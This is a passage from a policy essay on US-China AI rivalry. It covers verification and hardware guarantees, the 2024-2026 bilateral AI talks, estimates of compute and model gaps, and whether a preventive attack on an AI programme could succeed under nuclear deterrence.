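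Patell and Guest also propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which trampling would be difficult or impossible. A rival would not have to trust a government's intentions if that government had lost the means to harm it. Escrow, "active shields" and automatic degradation are among their more speculative mechanisms, partly because they depend on technology that does not exist. Under escrow, a government could leave something valuable with a neutral party, who would hand it over if the government broke its promise. But few assets would keep their value after AI had changed the balance of power, and the neutral party would have to be able to resist the strongest country in the world.

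The Soviet troop cuts of the late 1980s are a clear case of a state reassuring its rivals by giving up the means to attack them. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments had discounted decades of Soviet talk about peace, but removing those divisions made a surprise invasion of West Germany much harder, whatever Moscow intended. An AI programme has no obvious equivalent of a tank division, because the same models and chips serve offence, defence and business.

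### Hardware guarantees

AI chips might provide a way to verify limits on training. "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute" (2025), by James Petrie and three co-authors, proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that reveals tampering. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could refuse work that broke them, such as a training run above an agreed limit. It could also sign a record that the chip had taken part in a training run of a certain size, using a key that never leaves the enclosure. A foreign inspector could verify the signature without seeing the model.

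A guarantee of this kind could show how much compute a country had used and perhaps which tests a model had passed, but it would reveal much less about what the country meant to do with the model. A limit on compute would also weaken as methods improved. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, then after two years a fixed limit would allow results that had once required nine times as much compute.

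Each government would also have to trust the other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American-designed processor as a means of verifying American restraint unless its own engineers could examine the design and inspect random samples. Chips already in use lack the features needed for such verification, and neither government could be sure that the other had declared all its chips.

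Hardware guarantees could still reduce the commitment problem without being unbreakable, because they would delay the advantage gained by breaking them and give the rival warning. Suppose a government would need a year to strip out the controls or build a secret stock of chips, and inspectors would probably notice within three months. Its rival would then have nine months to negotiate, speed up its own work or prepare defences.

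### Détente and its limits

The historian Niall Ferguson calls for a new détente with China in "Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente" (2024), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Henry Kissinger directed the original détente, the American policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Ferguson argues that it was a way of competing without war and that a new version would not require Washington to appease China or expect it to change. It would mean long negotiations on subjects such as nuclear arms, trade and AI, with both governments accepting that they would continue to disagree over Taiwan.

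The agreements of the 1970s worked best where each side could check the other. When the Soviet Union built a radar that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, American satellites detected it. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed the same year, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running the largest germ-weapons programme in history. An agreement about what AI models may do would at present be more like the convention than the missile treaties, because compliance would be hard to check.

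Verification could not protect détente from other disputes. Détente collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although both governments broadly kept to the missile limits they had negotiated.

Promises to share a decisive technology fared worse. At Reykjavik in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. A Chinese leader could give the same answer to an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, since Washington will not sell China its best chips.

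The promise that Mazarr recommends has a working precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, including in years when their forces were fighting. The agreement doesn't require either side to trust the other's wider intentions, and both could answer a violation with nuclear weapons. Neither expects the other's facilities to produce something that would end its independence, whereas fear of that outcome makes a similar promise about AI harder to keep.

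### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required this, so Washington gave up little by agreeing, and neither government could inspect the other's command system to confirm compliance. The agreement also did not rule out using AI to interpret warnings and recommend a launch, which might matter more to a leader with only minutes to decide. Even so, officials can use the shared statement as a starting point for further talks.

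Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the firmer result came in September. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington days later. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times, said they had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

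The White House described similar terms but wrote "super intelligence" wherever China wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general, so the wording is not evidence that either government thinks systems far beyond human ability are near. The choice of officials may matter more. The White House's national security staff helped lead the American side in Geneva, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue of 2026. Senior economic officials can make decisions quickly, but a trade dispute could now interrupt safety talks.

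An incident channel could prevent a mistaken attack. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure and notes that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it has not attacked. The announced terms don't define an incident or specify who would answer. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. It required each country to notify the other immediately of events such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or the detection of unidentified objects by its missile-warning systems.

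Chinese negotiators seem to recognise the gap. In October, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that time had been short in September and that the governments hoped to settle specific questions in November. It suggested that they define what counts as a major risk, decide which events to report and how quickly, and agree on consequences for failing to report them. Even a precise channel would depend on officials' willingness to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

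The channel addresses misunderstanding but would do little about the commitment problem. In a telephone call, Washington could tell Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, but it could not prove what it would do with a decisive lead. The terms announced in September also did not include the central pledge Mazarr proposed, that neither country would attack the other's AI programme.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said this covered "any" military decisions and then that it barred autonomous AI from "major military actions". The difference is large because some defensive weapons on warships can already fire at incoming missiles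 automatically. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account said that the countries should keep AI under human control but, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, named no limits on military systems. Only one side has described the promise, and in two versions, so it gives a suspicious rival very little to rely on.

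The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's written account of the meeting included a plan to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a pledge of more cooperation on AI. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That assurance depends on both leaders staying in office, and Trump has about two years left, which clearly illustrates Patell and Guest's type shift problem. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

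The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the next round of the official dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, said that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November and were preparing for it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is not clear whether the officials met on the 27th or what they agreed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

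## How concentrated AI capability is, and whether a lead can become decisive

How much reassurance Beijing or Washington needs depends on how far ahead the other is, and on whether that lead could suddenly grow. The United States leads China on most measures of AI. It has at least seven times as much compute, but its released models are only about half a year ahead in quality.

### Who holds the compute

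Since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, bases these estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* on customs records and production data it collected. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

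*China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, more than double the ratio that the customs records imply. Counting chips by owner instead of location, or leaving out smuggled chips, would raise the ratio.

Smuggling makes China's total compute very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would hold about 12 per cent. China's share would be about 9 per cent at the low end of the smuggling estimate and about 17 per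 cent at the high end. Customs records provide some evidence of the trade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the figures include only verified systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so its figures for a Chinese company would not include compute the company rents in a foreign data centre.

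China cannot yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

National totals can still exaggerate the gap between the two countries' biggest projects. The leading American developers compete with each other, and according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably goes to users other than these developers. If one American company used a tenth of its country's compute, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the Chinese government could match it by pooling about 60 per cent of China's chips. That would leave far fewer chips for everyone else in China who needs them. Beijing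 has shown no sign of doing this, but a government that feared for its survival might.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese ones do now. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months in December 2026.

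Government testers get similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its overall ability to that of an American model from the previous December, and its skill in cyberattacks to that of one from February. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber tasks by four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

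Some analysts think China has already caught up. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model scored 3 per cent below its American rival in September, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which one ranking placed behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

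The disagreement comes partly from the tests. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent, show how much the choice matters.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
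| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can no longer distinguish between them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's own unpublished test it performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

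Kimi K3 did much worse in the British and American governments' cyber tests than in the public rankings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the best American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already attack a small, badly defended company by itself if someone gave it access to the network.

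All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, whereas an American company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. If it finished a model four months before release, and a Chinese company released its own immediately, a measured lag of six months would actually be ten. A secret Chinese military project would have the opposite effect, making the actual lag shorter than the measured one. Neither government can rule out that the other has something better than the public has seen.

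### Money and companies

The difference in spending is much larger than the difference in models. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that credits Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude government money and most of what large companies spend from their own revenue, so they probably understate China's spending. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

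Few companies are at the frontier. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. In China, the giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were at the domestic frontier. If one of them failed or its data centre were destroyed, China would therefore be set back less than it would have been a few years ago.

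### Whether a lead compounds

If American models stay half a year ahead and nothing else changes, the lead is useful but temporary. It could become decisive through the feedback loop that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, explain in *Against racing to AGI* that its advocates find this loop so important because they think AGI and a decisive advantage are close once AI can greatly accelerate AI research.

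Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems already do all the research, a system twice as capable works twice as fast, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. At that rate, even an endless series of doublings would fit into 48 months, although physical limits would stop it long before that. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

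If a rival follows the same path exactly six months behind, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival after a year. In the accelerating case, the leader is about ten times as capable when it completes its ninth doubling, in month 44. In the slowing case, the ratio falls to about 1.2 by the third doubling, in month 57. A constant lag is therefore reassuring only while the pace of progress is also steady.

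No laboratory has reached the starting point of this example, where people do none of the research. Until one does, the remaining human work limits the speed-up. If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go at most twice as fast, and if it did 80 per cent instantly, at most five times as fast. A company that lets AI write most of its code may therefore speed up its research only a little, because its staff still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

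Experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips has not accelerated. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in the 2023 surge. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their own compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, unless AI also improves chip production.

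The lag between Chinese and American models is an indirect test of whether the United States alone is benefiting from the loop. If American laboratories had gained a large speed-up that Chinese ones lacked, the lag should have grown, but the most recent estimate of six and a half months is slightly below the average since 2023. However, both countries might have gained a similar speed-up, or Chinese developers might have kept pace by copying. The lag would also not yet reflect an acceleration that began inside an American laboratory in the past few months.

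### How capability spreads

A follower can close the gap by waiting for methods to improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. Suppose China has a seventh of America's compute, puts the same share of it into its largest training run, and learns new methods as soon as American companies do. It could then match today's best American model in about 22 months at the slow rate and 6 months at the fast one. China's actual lag is close to 6 months, which suggests that either methods improve very quickly or Chinese developers have other help.

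Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can help trailing developers catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American companies help to supply the data used to train Chinese models. The committee argues for tougher measures against China, so it had reason to emphasise copying over Chinese skill. DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips, which 80,000 Hours calls revolutionary, are hard to explain as copying.

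Distillation brings a follower closer to the leader but does little to help it overtake. It also requires access to the stronger model, so an American company could shut out imitators by keeping its best system to itself, though it would lose the revenue from selling it. American companies are already trying to make distillation harder. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these defences and tighter export controls could widen China's lag to as much as nine months.

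Theft would be faster. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which take up about one terabyte for the largest open models. A thief could send them over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The owner would still have its copy and might never discover the theft.

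The theft or open publication of AI models would not make the two countries equal. If both had the same model, the one with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many copies of it to do more research, look for more software flaws and operate more drones. The spread of models removes the leader's advantage in model quality much faster than its advantage in how many copies it can run.

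Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Chinese laboratories' quicker release of new models could give them a large advantage if self-improvement turns out to depend on data from users.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, compare the American technology industry to past groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

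China's published policy fits this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Publishing models that anyone can download also seems inconsistent with pursuing a secret and decisive lead.

Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence, and Stokes sees AGI rising among Beijing's priorities. The House committee considers open publication a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Its report includes an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force. If the committee is right about the strategy, China is competing hard for customers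 and influence, which is a different goal from reaching superintelligence first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more convincingly about where the story of a race came from than about what Beijing wants. Even if American companies exaggerated China's ambitions, those ambitions could still exist. China's shortage of chips also makes its behaviour hard to interpret, because a government that expected to lose a race would have good reason to deny being in one. If Chinese leaders changed their minds and decided to race, the first visible sign might be something like the pooling of chips described earlier, or a decision to stop publishing the best models.

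Evidence that the United States is ahead may not reassure American officials. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that they treat other Chinese strengths as signs that China is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Some fear that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If Qian is right, Washington could fear being overtaken, which is a motive for preventive attack, even while its lead stays the same.

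### How large and how fast the shift could be

For a lead to be decisive, the leader has to turn it into usable power before its rival catches up. Suppose a new model helps American engineers design a better missile defence, which takes five years to build. If China lags by six months, its engineers would have an equally good model for four and a half of those years. They could use it to design countermeasures or copy the system. This supports Fearon's doubts about a sudden shift, at least for weapons that have to be built in factories.

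Cyberattacks are an exception, because the leader can use a new capability within days. American models are furthest ahead on some of the hardest cyber tasks, and a lag of four to seven months there would be long enough to break into many networks before Chinese defenders had equally good tools for finding the same flaws. This advantage could be serious without being decisive, because an attacker could not count on disabling every missile launcher and submarine through software, and would lose access as defenders repaired their systems.

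The gap in compute is larger but changes more slowly, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. If Huawei falls as far behind Nvidia as Epoch AI thinks possible, Beijing could expect its position to worsen steadily. In the earlier worked example, this gradual change did not lead to war.

A sudden shift would require AI to take over nearly all AI research, progress to speed up as a result, and the leader to keep its models from being stolen or copied. Each of these conditions is uncertain, and the measurements so far come from a period in which AI had not taken over nearly all AI research. A laboratory that reached that point might have commercial and security reasons not to disclose it. The other government would then have to decide how to respond based on public models that were months out of date.

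## Whether an attack on an AI programme could succeed at a bearable cost

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI would still have little reason to attack if the attack would probably fail or start a nuclear war. Sceptics expect these risks to restrain Washington and Beijing. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. The paper assumes that rapid progress towards AGI continues, so its conclusion is based on how governments would behave, not on the technology falling short.

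### When an attack would be most likely

A later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables: the kind of shift in power a leader expects, how well different attacks would work, what those attacks would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once stronger.

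Let *L* be the loss that a leader expects from being dominated, *p* the chance that the rival will become dominant if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting only if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 and the leader is certain that the rival would otherwise become dominant and that an attack would stop it, any cost below 100 is bearable. Doubt about either lowers that limit. A leader who thinks a war is coming anyway will count only the extra cost of fighting it now, which makes *C* smaller.

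According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the country behind has time to catch up. Clark concludes that an adviser who convinces a president that AI could transform the balance of power may be right, but may also make a preventive attack more likely.

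The paper's other main finding, which also appears in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM and most other accounts concentrate instead on attacks by the laggard. A state that already had AGI might use it to locate a rival's facilities and limit the damage from retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. A laggard would have to attack a stronger opponent with weaker tools. If the United States reached AGI first, the greater danger would therefore be an American attack to keep China from following.

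### Whether a rival would see the danger coming

Foreign governments can count a laboratory's chips and photograph its data centres, but they cannot reliably infer from these what it has achieved. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and hardware than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, expects more such surprises, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as hardware and are much harder to see from outside.

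He describes two opposite mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, the first kind of mistake leads to war.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is secretly close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where this was true and 20 per cent of cases where it was not. There would then be an 8 per cent chance of a true alarm and an 18 per cent chance of a false one, so only about 31 per cent of alarms would be true. For the leader in the calculation above, the highest bearable cost of an attack falls from 100 to 31.

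Arnold fears that a government may risk war on an alarm that is probably false, because overlooking a real breakthrough could be fatal and it may decide that it cannot wait for better evidence. A sceptic would say that no sane leader would do so. The calculation allows for either response. A leader who put the loss from domination at 300 would accept a cost of about 92 on the same weak evidence, nearly as much as the first leader, who put the loss at 100, would have accepted when certain. Poor information therefore restrains a leader who regards domination as a serious setback more than one who regards it as the end of the country.

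Arnold gives further reasons why better spying might not solve the problem. A breakthrough might take effect before anyone abroad had understood it. Spies would also have many places to watch, since the United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, many spread over several sites. A government might also publish false evidence that it was behind, to avoid sabotage, and a rival that suspected this would stop trusting reassuring evidence. Monitoring would also cause quarrels, because an agent who copies files to find out how far a programme has got is hard to distinguish from one who copies them to catch up.

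Beijing might also see American progress clearly and not think it called for an attack. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with these views would want American research to continue so that it could copy the results, and bombing the laboratories would interrupt that research.

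### How long an attack would set a programme back

Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, was a malicious program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported internal American estimates that Iran's nuclear programme had lost 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more doubtful, because Iran's output of enriched uranium was soon rising again.

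Even the higher estimate is of a delay, and the software worked partly because nobody expected it. An AI programme could also preserve more through an attack than a uranium plant could. A laboratory can store copies of its models in several places, and its researchers would still know how they built them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one. It could also spread the work over many sites or put it underground.

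Rapid chip deliveries help the defender. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds sales are growing, and an attack destroys part of the stock while deliveries continue on schedule. The table shows how long the country would take to regain its pre-attack stock.

| Share of AI chips destroyed | Months to recover |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.2 |
| 20 per cent | 2.4 |
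| 50 per cent | 5.3 |
| 90 per cent | 8.4 |
| All | 9.1 |

An attacker would have to destroy about 58 per cent of the country's AI chips to cause the six-month delay that Delaney uses as his test. An attack on one company's largest site would fall far short, as long as the government was willing to move the work to other companies' machines.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because chips need a building, cooling and electricity, which can take longer to replace. Some evidence comes from the Persian Gulf, where Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain on 1 March 2026. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, the Uptime Institute, which studies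 data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack disabled two of them. The usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that banking, payments, food delivery and business software all suffered. Further strikes followed, and by the time the United States and Iran had reached an uneasy truce, Amazon's status page indicated that full service was still months away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

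The strikes support Hendrycks and his co-authors' claim that data centres are fragile, since a country much weaker than the United States disabled modern facilities for months with drones and missiles. They are weaker evidence of how long an attack could delay frontier AI, because these data centres served ordinary customers in one region. A laboratory that lost a comparable site could look for capacity elsewhere, and the delay would depend on how much it found. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work.

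A delay of months can matter when the two countries' AI capabilities are close. China is now about six and a half months behind, so an attack that stopped American progress for seven months would put it level or slightly ahead, if the United States did not retaliate against Chinese laboratories. Mueller argues that retaliation in kind might not deter the weaker side, because a state that was losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to cripple a better one.

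Mueller also notes that an attack subtle enough to deny tends to do limited damage, so in the terms used above, attacks with a high *s* also have a high *C*. However, a government has little reason to refrain from an attack that costs almost nothing to attempt, Mueller adds, even when its chance of success is tiny. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against missile strikes than against covert sabotage.

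The attacker would also have to strike repeatedly to prolong a delay. If each attack gained six months and carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, holding the rival back for three years would take six attacks, with a total risk of about 26 per cent. Frelinger and Mueller, and Burdette and Demelash, propose dispersing and hardening data centres to make such attacks harder. Mueller warns that an adversary can attack whatever remains unprotected, including power supplies and staff, and that protection costs money and slows research.

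The country behind could also steal its rival's model instead of attacking the programme. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very probably steal an American model under present security. In a comment below their essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If theft achieves most of what an attack would, with a much smaller risk of war, a rational laggard would steal first. This supports the sceptics only as long as theft remains possible, and Washington has many other reasons to prevent it.

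If an attack had a 50% chance of delaying the rival long enough, the highest bearable cost in the calculation would fall from 31 to about 15.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear weapons raise *C*, because an attack on a nuclear power's territory might lead to a nuclear war. They also lower *L*, because a state that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate however good the enemy's AI becomes. Fearon bases his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues on this second effect. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive the enmity of a great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite the enormous American advantage in wealth and weapons.

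Fearon argues that AI could change this only by making possible either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. A simulation would test the plan only against its designers' assumptions about the enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

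Suppose the attacker had to destroy 200 targets and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. It would expect to miss two, and its chance of missing none would be about 13 per cent. If AI raised its chance with each target to 99.9 per cent, the chance of missing none would rise to about 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one nuclear weapon survives. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a single undetected flaw, such as a decoy that fooled every sensor, could spoil the whole attack.

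Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House's National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied which nuclear forces AI might expose, and discussed their conclusions with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers must rely mainly on faint, low-pitched sounds in an ocean that shipping is making noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out traces that people would miss, but the submarine's owner could jam the sensors or mislead searchers by playing submarine recordings elsewhere.

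Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed. Analysts already have many satellite images and know what the vehicles look like, partly because Beijing parades them. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to search. The defender could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

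These arguments apply more strongly to the American deterrent than to the Chinese one. The United States relies heavily on submarines, whereas China depends mainly on silos and mobile launchers, and Western navies generally consider China's few submarines noisier than American ones. If AI exposes either country's nuclear forces, it will probably expose China's first. That makes China's growing arsenal and its move towards launching on warning easier to understand, although both began before most governments took superintelligence seriously.

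Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider command networks the most plausible weak point. Leaders in a deep bunker can survive an attack, but they still have to get an order to their missiles. Fearon thinks an attack could disable these networks only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the networks recovered. Defenders could also isolate the networks more strictly from outside computers. He concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could manipulate a country's leaders directly, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

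A perfect missile defence faces similar obstacles. An attacker can add missiles, decoys or warheads that change course, or find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly out of concern about American defences.

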